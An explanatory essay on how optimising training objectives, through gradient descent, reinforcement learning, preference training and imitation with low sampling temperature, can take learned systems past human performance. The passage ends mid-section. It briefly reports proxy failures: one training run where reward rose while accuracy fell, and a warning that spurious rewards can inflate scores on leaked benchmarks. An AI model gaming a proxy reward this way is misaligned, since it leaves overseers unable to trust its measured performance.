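# How optimising a training objective can take learned systems beyond human performance

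## What a training objective is and how training improves on it

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs without writing out the rules they follow. People choose a numerical measure of how well a program does some task, called the training objective, and a computer then searches for a program that scores well on it. Systems made this way have surpassed the best human players at Go and human skill at working out how a protein folds, though the engineers who made them could do neither at that level. The steps of the search help explain how this is possible, because very little in them depends on people.

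Textbooks usually start from the definition that the computer scientist Tom Mitchell (1997) gives in *Machine Learning*. A program learns if its performance at a task, T, as measured by P, improves with experience, E. In his checkers example, T is playing the game, P is the percentage of games won and E is practice games. A program whose win rate rises from 2 to 3 per cent with practice has learned, and so has one whose win rate rises from 98 to 99 per cent. Somebody has to choose P, and the definition doesn't restrict the choice. It also doesn't refer to understanding or set a level of skill at which learning should stop.

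### Models and parameters

Cotra, in *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, explains the search with the example of a programmer who plays tic-tac-toe poorly but wants a program that plays it well. The programmer cannot write down a good strategy but can write a template for a program that takes in the moves so far and outputs a legal next move. Every way of filling in the template is a possible player. The computer can list them all, play each against the others and keep the one that wins most often. The programmer needs to supply only the template and the rule for counting wins, not any skill at the game.

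A model is a template whose blanks have been filled in with numbers, called parameters. In y = ax + b, the parameters are a and b. A neural network is a bigger template. Its first layer takes a list of numbers, computes several weighted sums of them and applies a simple function to each sum. One common function turns negative sums into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The results go to the next layer, which does the same. The weights are the parameters. Cotra's toy network has ten of them, while the largest networks in regular use in 2021 had hundreds of billions. The input can be almost any material, since a photograph, a chess position or a sentence can each be turned into a list of numbers.

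### One step of gradient descent

A model with a hundred billion weights has too many possible settings to try them all, so training starts from one setting, usually random, and improves it a little at a time. This requires a loss, a number that gets smaller as the model's errors do. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, notes that the loss is what optimisation theory calls the "objective function", and that minimising it is a convention. An objective can be maximised by flipping its sign and minimising the result.

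The smallest useful example has one parameter and one piece of data. The model is y = wx and the data point is x = 1, y = 3. At x = 1 the model's prediction is just w, so its squared error is

L(w) = (w − 3)²

Start at w = 0, where the loss is 9. The slope of the loss, its derivative, is 2(w − 3), which at this point is −6. A negative slope means that the loss falls as w rises. Gradient descent moves the parameter against the slope, by the slope times a small number called the step size. With a step size of 0.1,

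new w = 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6

and the loss is now (0.6 − 3)² = 5.76. At 0.6 the slope is −4.8, so the second step takes w to 1.08 and the loss to about 3.69. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3.

Suppose a person had guessed w = 2.5 for the same problem. After eight steps, w is about 2.497, slightly worse than the guess. After nine, it is about 2.597, which is better. Each step is calculated from the data point, the current value of w and the step size. The calculation doesn't include any level of human performance, so reaching one doesn't slow or stop the process. The steps get smaller only because w is getting close to 3.

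The loss is calculated the same way wherever the 3 came from, but its meaning depends on the source. A lower loss means a better fit to the world if the 3 is a measurement of the world, but if it is an answer that a person wrote down, a loss of zero means agreeing with that person, including their mistakes.

Real networks differ from this toy example mostly in scale. The gradient lists the slope of the loss for each parameter, and each step changes all the parameters at once. Calculating the slopes over all the data at every step would take too much computation, so the usual method, stochastic gradient descent, uses a small random batch each time. The toy loss has a single lowest point, but the loss of a deep network usually has many separate dips, and descent can settle in a poor one or stall on a flat stretch. Dive into Deep Learning adds that the randomness of the batches can move the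 parameters out of a dip, and that approximate solutions are still very useful. Nothing in the arithmetic limits a network to human performance or guarantees that it will get that far.

### Reward and policy

Squared error can only be calculated when there is a right answer to compare with. Reinforcement learning deals with the common situation where there is only a way of telling how well things went. The system, called an agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The rule it uses to pick actions is called its policy.

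*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that learns by trial and error. The state is the room temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within 2 degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is random and the temperature swings widely. Over many trials, the actions that led to reward become more likely, until the thermostat has learned a rule that nobody gave it, roughly "on below 70, off above".

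What training tries to make large is the average total reward over a run:

J(π) = average of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as one now. When the policy is a neural network that gives each action a probability, gradient steps work here too, with the sign flipped so that they increase J instead of reducing a loss. The thermostat's designer chose the 2-degree band, so a policy that holds the room at 68.5 degrees scores exactly as well as one that holds it at 70, even if the household minds the difference.

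### Four things that go by the name of performance

People use "performance" for at least four quantities, and a system can do well on one while doing badly on another. In the one-parameter model from earlier, suppose x is the number of hours a plumber works and y is the bill in tens of dollars. The plumber charges $10 for the visit plus $20 an hour. The training data is a single bill of $30 for one hour's work.

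The training objective is the squared error on that bill, and gradient descent drives it towards zero as w approaches 3. At w = 3 the model fits the bill exactly, but it predicts $60 for a two-hour job that costs $50, an error of 20 per cent. Generalisation is how well a model does on cases that were not in its training data, and it is usually what the person doing the training cares about. The optimiser works only on the training error, which is why Dive into Deep Learning calls the goals of optimisation and of deep learning "fundamentally different".

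A benchmark score is the result on a fixed set of test cases, usually a public one, and it is the number that appears in announcements. Researchers use it to estimate generalisation, but it can be a poor estimate. The plumbing model would get full marks on a benchmark of one-hour jobs, or on one that contained the bill it was trained on. Overlap between test and training data is a practical worry for language models, which train on text from across the web. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) warn in *Olmo 3* that when test questions have leaked into earlier training data, rewarding a model for spurious reasons can raise its score as much as rewarding it for right answers. Small tests can also mislead. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes a ranking based on 36 test samples that changed when 500 were used.

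The intended goal is what somebody wanted in the first place. Perhaps the household wants to know whether to hire this plumber or another one. An accurate forecast of the bill helps with that, but it carries no information about whether the pipes will leak afterwards. The forecast is a proxy, a measurable substitute for the goal, and a proxy can improve while the thing it stands for gets worse. Verma also had a training run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

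### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Developers train it in stages, and the objective changes along the way. The companies with the strongest models publish few details, but Ettinger and colleagues released the data, code and intermediate versions of the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 along with the finished models.

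In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict text. At each point in the training text, it gives a probability to the token that came next, and the objective is to maximise the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities; *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the full formula. A probability of 0.9 adds −0.11 to the sum, 0.5 adds −0.69 and 0.01 adds −4.61, so confident mistakes lower the sum most. Training therefore raises the probability the model gives to what the writer wrote. The Olmo 3 team trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in this way, then on another 100 billion selected to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge.

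Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush and then runs on into the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009, much as a scraped web page might. To get a model that answers and stops, developers fine-tune the base model on instructions paired with good responses. The model is still learning by imitation. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that fine-tuning uses the same next-token loss as pretraining and changes only the text.

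The next stage uses comparisons because picking the better of two answers is often easier than writing a good one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the gap d between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer, 1/(1 + e^−d), so a gap of 1 means 73 per cent and a gap of 2 means 88 per cent. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and gradient steps make the high-scoring ones more likely. Lambert calls this reward "at best a proxy objective", and developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its state at the start of the stage. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose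 approach others followed, needed comparisons on only about 33,000 prompts for its reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a simpler method used by the Olmo team, trains the language model directly on the compared pairs, without a reward model.

Learning from checked outcomes is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it as replacing the learned reward model with a fixed rule-based verifier. For a mathematics problem, the verifier compares the final answer with the known one. For code, it runs the tests. The model makes many attempts, and training raises the probability of those that pass. People still have to pose the problems and write the checks, but they don't have to show the model how to solve the problems or give an opinion on its solutions. In Verma's description, fine-tuning on examples teaches form, preference training teaches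 taste, and verifiable rewards teach judgment. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that made the method famous, developed long step-by-step reasoning from rewards for correct answers and correct format. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the approach as now dominant for reasoning models and agents.

In the published cases, most of the computing still goes into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. By Lambert's figures, DeepSeek spent 2.8 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) on pretraining the model underneath R1 and 147,000, about 5 per cent of that, on R1's reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues report roughly 47 days of pretraining for the larger Olmo 3 model and 9 days for everything after it. The share spent on later stages is growing, however. Reinforcement learning for a later version, Olmo 3.1 Think, took four weeks on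 200 GPUs, or about 134,000 GPU-hours, which is about a seventh of the main pretraining run. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 also finds that gains in capability increasingly come from the stages after pretraining.

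## Why one system is better than another only by some measure

Training makes a system better according to its objective, but two sensible objectives can disagree about which of two systems is better. Suppose that tomorrow's rainfall will be 0 mm with probability 0.6 and 10 mm with probability 0.4. One forecaster predicts 4 mm and another predicts 0. Their average squared errors are

forecast of 4: 0.6 × 4² + 0.4 × 6² = 24

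forecast of 0: 0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 10² = 40

so the forecast of 4 is better. Absolute error is the size of the miss without the squaring. It gives

forecast of 4: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8

forecast of 0: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

so the forecast of 0 is better.

The two forecasters can agree about the chances of rain and still give different forecasts, one 4 mm and the other 0 mm. Squaring the error makes one miss of 10 mm count as much as a hundred misses of 1 mm, which favours a number between the possible amounts, even though it will never rain exactly 4 mm. A reservoir manager would want the 4 mm forecasts, because over many such days they add up to the right amount of water. Somebody who wants the forecast to be exactly right as often as possible would want the 0 mm forecasts. Anyone who trains a neural network to forecast the weather also has to choose between these measures.

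Changing the measure can't reverse every comparison. A forecast of 12 mm has a larger error than a forecast of 10 mm whether the day turns out wet or dry, so the 10 mm forecast is better on any measure that penalises larger errors more. Such measures can rank two forecasts differently only when each forecast is closer in some cases and further off in others.

In general, forecasting the mean (here 4) minimises average squared error, and forecasting the median (here 0) minimises average absolute error. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how much trouble this can cause, using a simulated asset price over 100,000 days. A statistician, who knows the process that generates the prices, forecasts the true mean each day. An optimist always forecasts 5, and a pessimist 0.05. Mr. Bayes has the statistician's knowledge and also knows in advance which measure will apply. Lower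 scores are better.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error as a share of the actual price | Error as a share of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Without Mr. Bayes, the statistician wins only on squared error. The pessimist, who knows nothing about the prices, wins on two of the other measures, and the optimist wins on the last. Error as a share of the actual price is popular in business. In a 2007 survey that Gneiting cites, 44 per cent of respondents used it and 9 per cent used squared error. To do best on this measure, Mr. Bayes forecasts an oddly low 0.0000000001, because when the price is close to zero, a forecast that is too high can miss by thousands of times the price, while a forecast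 of almost nothing misses by about 100 per cent every day.

Gneiting advises telling forecasters the measure beforehand or asking them for a particular quantity, such as the mean. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) makes the same point about conflict forecasts. Asking for the mean and then scoring by absolute error is incoherent, because a forecaster who had known the measure would have given the median.

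### Changing a reward without changing the ranking

A designer can multiply every reward by the same positive number, or add the same number to every reward, without changing which policy earns more on average. Suppose one policy always earns 5 and another has an even chance of earning 0 or 9, which averages 4.5. Multiplying every reward by 10 makes the averages 50 and 45, while adding 100 instead makes them 105 and 104.5. Replacing each reward r with ar + b changes the average in the same way, so the order of the policies stays the same if a is positive and reverses if a is negative.

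Squaring every reward can change which policy ranks higher. Suppose one policy always earns 5, while another gambles on an even chance of 0 or 9, which averages 4.5. The certain 5 is better on average, but after squaring it becomes 25, while the gamble averages 40.5. Squaring still keeps the individual results in the same order, with 9 above 5 and 5 above 0. A designer can therefore rank every outcome correctly and still get the wrong policy, because the sizes of the gaps between rewards determine which risks are worth taking. Scoring a system on the best of several attempts, instead of the average, also favours the gamble.

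Tasks with many steps allow a few more harmless changes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give the full list for tasks that go on indefinitely, with later rewards discounted by γ. Multiplying by a positive number is on it. So is spreading an action's reward differently over its possible results while keeping the same average, for instance by paying 20 or 0 on the toss of a coin instead of a flat 10. The remaining item, potential shaping, attaches a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. Over a whole run the additions are

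[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Everything cancels except the number for the starting state, which the policy can't influence. A designer can therefore give a robot points for getting closer to its target, as long as the robot loses them when it moves away. Any change that isn't a combination of these three alters how at least one pair of policies compare.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) connects this to the simpler rule by showing that shaping and positive scaling together amount exactly to multiplying a run's total reward by a positive number and adding a constant. Rewards for situations that can never arise don't matter either, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes.

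Adding a constant to every step is a case of potential shaping when runs never end. With γ = 0.9, an extra 1 per step adds 10 to every policy's total. When a policy can finish early, the constant can change which policy scores higher. Suppose a robot in a maze loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for getting out. Leaving in 3 steps scores 7 and leaving in 8 scores 2. If the designer adds 2 to each step's reward, perhaps to avoid negative numbers, the quick exit scores 13 and the slow one scores 18.

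Two reward functions can be almost identical numerically and still rank policies in opposite orders. For example, one might give 0.01 for turning left and nothing for turning right, while the other does the reverse. Skalse and Abate point out that the numerical distance between such functions can be arbitrarily small, while multiplying a reward function by a thousand produces one that is far from the original but ranks all policies the same way.

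The number of turns over which reward is counted can matter as much as the reward itself. In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn with one that earns 0.2 per turn while exploring for 80 turns, then 1.0 per turn. Their totals are about 90 and 36 after 100 turns, and about 900 and 936 after 1,000. The explorer overtakes at turn 640, so a comparison that ends before then favours the other agent.

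### The no-free-lunch theorem

A theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 seems to prove that no system can be better than another in general. Under the theorem, any two search algorithms perform equally well when their performance is averaged over all possible problems. Each problem assigns a score from a finite list to every place in a finite set, and all such assignments are equally likely. After any given number of looks at new places, no method of choosing where to look does better on average than choosing at random.

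For example, three closed boxes each contain a prize or nothing, and a searcher may open two of them. Anna opens box 1, then box 2 if she found a prize and box 3 if she didn't. Ben also opens box 1 first, then box 3 if he found a prize and box 2 if he didn't. If all eight ways of filling the boxes are equally likely, Anna and Ben each find one prize on average, because the contents of an open box carry no information about the closed ones.

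Now suppose that boxes 1 and 2 always have the same contents. Over the four of the eight arrangements that fit this, Anna averages 1.25 prizes and Ben 0.75. Over the other four, where boxes 1 and 2 differ, the averages are reversed. So Anna's method does better than Ben's in half of the arrangements and worse by the same amount in the other half.

The theorem requires an average over all possible worlds, weighted equally. Almost all of these worlds are patternless. For example, fewer than one in a thousand strings of 1,000 bits can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. The problems people have are full of patterns. Neighbouring towns have similar weather, and objects that fell yesterday fall today. A learner that uses these patterns can do well at many real tasks, and its losses come on patternless problems that hardly ever arise.

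The theorem rules out a learner that is better at every conceivable problem, but a single system could still be better than people at everything people do, because those tasks are a tiny and highly structured subset of conceivable problems. The theorem also applies to human learning, which likewise depends on the world having the patterns it is suited to.

### Abilities that serve many objectives

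Mr. Bayes came first or tied for first on all four measures of forecasting. No single forecast could have done that, but he knew how the prices arise, so he could work out the best forecast for each measure. Memory, planning and fast learning are also useful for a great many goals, which is the best reason to think that "better" isn't entirely relative.

Legg and Hutter tried to turn the idea into a number. They start from an informal definition of intelligence, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and arrive at

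Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the average total reward that the agent π receives in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about a thousandth and one with a 20-bit description about a millionth.

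The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. They give the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people would continue it with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits these four numbers but gives 58 next, which would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, has very low intelligence by this measure, because chess is only one environment and its description is long enough to give it a tiny weight. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation would score higher, since it would learn a little in almost every environment. AIXI scores highest. It is a theoretical agent that weighs every environment consistent with its observations so far and picks the action with the highest expected reward.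 No computer can run AIXI, and none can calculate Υ exactly, because there is no general procedure for finding K. Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would rank, but suggest they might not score especially high compared with some learning algorithms, since so much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory input.

An obvious objection to the weights is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or strictly on the abstract computer (the reference machine) that runs it. Switching machines changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but K is in an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter accept that changing the machine can reverse the ranking of two agents, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly capable agents if the machines are simple.

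*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much an agent's score on Hutter's own measure can depend on the reference machine, which sets the weight of each environment. For any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes. For the agent that does nothing, this machine gives nearly all the weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, and gives zero reward for ever once it does anything else. Another reference machine can bring AIXI's score down almost to zero by giving most of the weight to an environment where the first move decides whether the reward is 1 for ever or 0 for ever, and AIXI makes the losing move. AIXI is certain to score highest only when the measure uses AIXI's own reference machine, a condition that Bill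 Hibbard also states in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

A defender of the measure can answer that nobody would choose such a machine, and Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural. But it is hard to define a natural one. They describe Markus Müller's attempt to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution. One could instead require a machine to have a short translation into some standard machine, but somebody would have to choose the standard. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats Legg and Hutter's weights as one option in a large family, in which any set of non-negative weights gives a measure of intelligence.

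Leike and Hutter also prove that weights are unavoidable at this level of generality. Over all the environments a computer could simulate, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, because there is always an environment that rewards being the other agent. This result is close in spirit to the no-free-lunch theorem, and neither rules out one system winning on every measure in a limited set, as Mr. Bayes did. A system could therefore be better than another by every measure anyone has a use for, and in ordinary speech that would be enough to call it better.

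### Geach on the word "good"

The philosopher Peter Geach reached a similar view from the grammar of the word "good". In *Good and Evil* (1956), he distinguishes adjectives like "red" from adjectives like "big". A red book is a book and is red, and these two facts are independent. A big flea is big only for a flea, and it isn't a big animal. Geach argues that "good" always works like "big". Suppose he sees from a distance that something is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car. Together they know that it is a red car. They couldn't learn in this way that it is a good car, because neither could see whether it was good without knowing what it was.

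On this view, a claim that something is good is incomplete without a noun, and some nouns are too general to complete it. Geach gives the example of "event". Caesar's murder was bad for a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god, but Geach thinks it senseless to ask whether it was a good event. "System" seems nearly as general. Deep Blue was a good chess player, but calling it a good system adds nothing until somebody specifies what the system is for.

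Geach didn't think this made goodness a matter of taste. He compares "good" with "the square of". You can't square every number by multiplying it by the same number, but each number has only one square. In the same way, he thinks, the noun that "good" describes fixes the standard. This works better for knives than for forecasts, because everyone in the rainfall example knows what a forecast is, and that still doesn't settle whether 4 or 0 is the good one.

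Many philosophers think Geach proved too little. *Is anything just plain good?* (Almotahari and Hosein, 2014) sets out the two usual replies. One is that a word can need a noun in some uses but not in others. A famous stamp collector may be famous only among stamp collectors, but Muhammad Ali was just plain famous. Similarly, "good" may need a noun when applied to cars but not when applied to pleasure. The other reply is that English grammar is a poor guide to what exists. If "good" can't express plain goodness, philosophers can invent a word, "good*", that does.

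Almotahari and Hosein doubt that anything is just plain good. They argue that if plain goodness existed and we could think about it, we could use "good" to mean it in "pleasure is good". We could then also use the word that way in phrases like "a good thing of its kind", but there it never has that meaning. They are arguing against the moral theory that people ought to produce as much goodness as possible, and that dispute is still open. It matters less for comparing machines. If some things are just plain good, then we can also rank systems by how much of them they bring about. That may be the most important measure, but the better chess player could still rank lower on it.

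### Should AI be general or specialised?

Leading AI researchers began arguing publicly about the same questions in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that human intelligence only looks general to humans, and that people are terrible at chess. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, and cited the no-free-lunch theorem. But he said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis considers a system general if it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he said brains and large AI models both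 come close. He was more impressed that people had invented chess, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, argue that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only when humans are the baseline. They think the field should stop aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI) and aim instead for a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure such a system by how fast it learns new skills.

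Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialisation partly from the no-free-lunch theorem and partly from limited resources. A system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. Training a network on several tasks at once can also make it worse at some of them, when the tasks compete for the same parameters. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded by concentrating on one problem. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that we should use different AI systems to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry. They reply to Hassabis that even if a brain could in principle compute anything, real limits on time and memory restrict it to a small fraction of the possible problems.

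The theorem is the weakest part of this because it concerns the average over all possible problems, and hardly anyone wants an AI that is good at all of them. The argument from resources is stronger, but it depends on the assumption that learning one task helps little with others. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on many tasks can help when they share an underlying structure. Experiments are needed to find out whether proteins and laundry share enough structure, and whether a large general system can beat a smaller specialist. At the same size and cost, a specialist has an advantage on its own task unless training on other tasks would help enough to make up for the loss of focus.

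The two sides also disagree less than their language suggests. Hassabis concedes that finite systems specialise, and LeCun's side wants a system that can learn anything a human can do, which most people would call general. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which measure to use. Suppose one system can do a thousand jobs well but is slow to learn another, while a second can do only ten but can learn any new one in a day. Someone who measures what a system can do today will prefer the first, and Goldfeder and colleagues would prefer the second.

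Whether AGI has already arrived also depends on the measure used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only where the definition counts performance on tasks. It failed under definitions based on levels of capability, on the range of abilities that psychologists test, and on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Definitions based on economic value could not be applied without data on how far AI was replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, and AI has improved a great deal since then, so the individual verdicts may no longer hold. But the definitions produced different results for the same systems on the same evidence, and better systems won't necessarily make those results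 agree, because the definitions measure different things.

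## How a system trained to imitate people can outperform them

A language model in pretraining scores best when its predictions match what people wrote, and a chess program trained on human games scores best when it predicts the moves people played. No machine can beat people when the measure is agreement with them. But the trained system may do better than the people it learned from on another measure, such as how many games it wins or how many of its answers are true.

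A system that fits people's answers perfectly also repeats their mistakes, which is an obvious reason to doubt that it could outperform them. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes the aim of the whole field as replicating an expert's behaviour, with the learner "not in general intended to outperform the expert". The advantages it lists are mostly practical. For instance, a small network that copies a slow planning program can run faster than the original or handle problems too large for it. The paper also describes exceptions, such as inverse reinforcement learning, which works out what reward would explain the expert's behaviour and then trains a policy on that reward. The policy can end up better than the expert, but only because training has a second objective. More surprisingly, plain imitation can sometimes outperform the expert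 too.

### Why a perfect imitator earns the average

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave the phenomenon its name and a definition. Several experts answer questions, each with their own probabilities of giving each answer. A reward scores every answer, and R is the average reward that an expert or a model earns. The model trains on a large set of questions, each answered by an expert picked at random. Transcendence means that

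R(model) > R(best expert)

so outperforming a typical expert isn't enough.

Their first result is that a perfect imitator can't do this. Language models train on a loss called cross-entropy, which is the pretraining objective with its sign flipped, and it is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. Each expert supplies an equal share of the answers, so these frequencies are the average of the experts' probabilities. If one of two experts gives an answer 90 per cent of the time and the other gives it 30 per cent of the time, the model gives it a probability of 0.6. An average reward is the reward for each answer multiplied by its probability, all added up, so averaging the probabilities also averages the rewards:

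R(model) = [R(expert 1) + … + R(expert k)] / k

If the experts score 50, 60 and 70, the imitator scores their average, 60. An average can't exceed the highest score in it, so the imitator can at most tie with the best expert, and only when all the experts are equally good.

The proof already assumes that the model has unlimited data and can fit any function, so a bigger network or a longer training run wouldn't help. But it also makes two assumptions that don't have to hold in practice. It assumes that the model gives its answers with exactly the probabilities it learned, and that every expert is equally likely to answer every question.

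### Low temperature as a majority vote

A language model outputs probabilities, and whoever runs it decides how to turn them into an answer, usually by setting a temperature, τ. The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1.

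Suppose that experts give the right answer 60 per cent of the time and each of four wrong answers 10 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 1, a model that imitates them is also right 60 per cent of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, giving 0.36 for the right answer and 0.01 for each wrong one, and rescales them to sum to 1, so the model is right 90 per cent of the time. At 0.25 it is right 99.7 per cent of the time, and if it always takes the most probable answer, it is right 100 per cent of the time.

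Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the experts, and it works for the same reason that a group of people can outperform its members. The right answer only needs more votes than any single wrong answer, not an actual majority, so 20 per cent can be enough if the other 80 per cent is split among wrong answers that each get less than 20.

A majority vote among experts gives the wrong answer when most of them make the same mistake. If 60 per cent of them share one wrong belief and 40 per cent are right, a model trained to imitate them scores 40 per cent at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces this to 31 per cent, and always taking the most probable answer reduces it to 0. Low temperature favours the most common answer in the data, whether or not it is true.

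Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature produces transcendence (outperforming every expert the model learned from) exactly when the model's most probable answer scores higher, on average, than the best expert does. This can happen even with a single expert. A player who knows the best of ten moves but picks at random 30 per cent of the time will play the best move 73 per cent of the time. A model trained only on this player will play it every time at low temperature.

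A low sampling temperature also helps when the experts know different things. Suppose each of five experts is perfect on a different fifth of the questions and guesses at random among ten options on the rest. Each expert scores 28 per cent. A model that imitates the five equally gives the right answer to any question a probability of 0.28 and each wrong answer 0.08, so a low temperature again raises its score to 100 per cent. The example is generous, because people who don't know an answer seldom guess at random.

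### The chess experiment

Chess was a convenient test because players have ratings. Zhang and colleagues started with about a billion games that people played in 2023 on Lichess, a free chess site. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, to predict the next character in the written record of a game. Each model had 50 million parameters. One learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300 and a third from players up to 1500. None of them received the rules, the players' ratings or a view of the board. Zhang and colleagues then rated each model from 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

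At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. A player rated 1500 would normally score more than nine points out of ten against a player rated 1000, so the model capped at 1000 was far better than any player in its training data. The gain disappeared at higher temperatures, as the theory predicts.

Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games by the model capped at 1000 and found that the low temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23 to 30 per cent. Weak players often play sensibly until they make a bad mistake, and different players make different mistakes. In one example, White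 has pinned Black's rook to the queen, and only one of the rook's moves avoids a heavy loss. The model settles on that move as the temperature falls.

The model trained on games capped at 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because its training data was less diverse. A player rated 1000 may be something like a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but the mistakes that separate a 1500 player from a 2000 player aren't random, because players at 1500 tend to make the same ones. To check the diversity of the data, they measured how widely players' choices varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times. The choices varied most in the games capped at 1000 and least in those capped at 1500.

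This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. The experiment used only three caps, and positions from the middle of a game almost never recur, so the measurement leaves most of them out. A simpler possible explanation is that a model of this size, playing without a board, can't get much beyond 1500 whatever games it learns from. Training larger models on the same games would help to decide between the two explanations.

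Zhang and colleagues also tested several existing language models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on questions about Wikipedia passages, and lower temperatures improved the models' answers. They don't think any of their results show that models can invent things, because removing errors is not evidence that a model could find a solution that a human expert couldn't devise.

### Three ways to do better than every source

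Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, look for other ways a model can outperform the best expert it learns from. They needed facts that no model had seen before, so they took the structure of part of Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model replace all the names with invented ones. The invented world has about 25,000 people, places and things, and 54,500 facts, such as that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss. Simulated experts, each knowing some of the facts, write paragraphs about this world. A language model trains on the paragraphs and then has to complete sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is".

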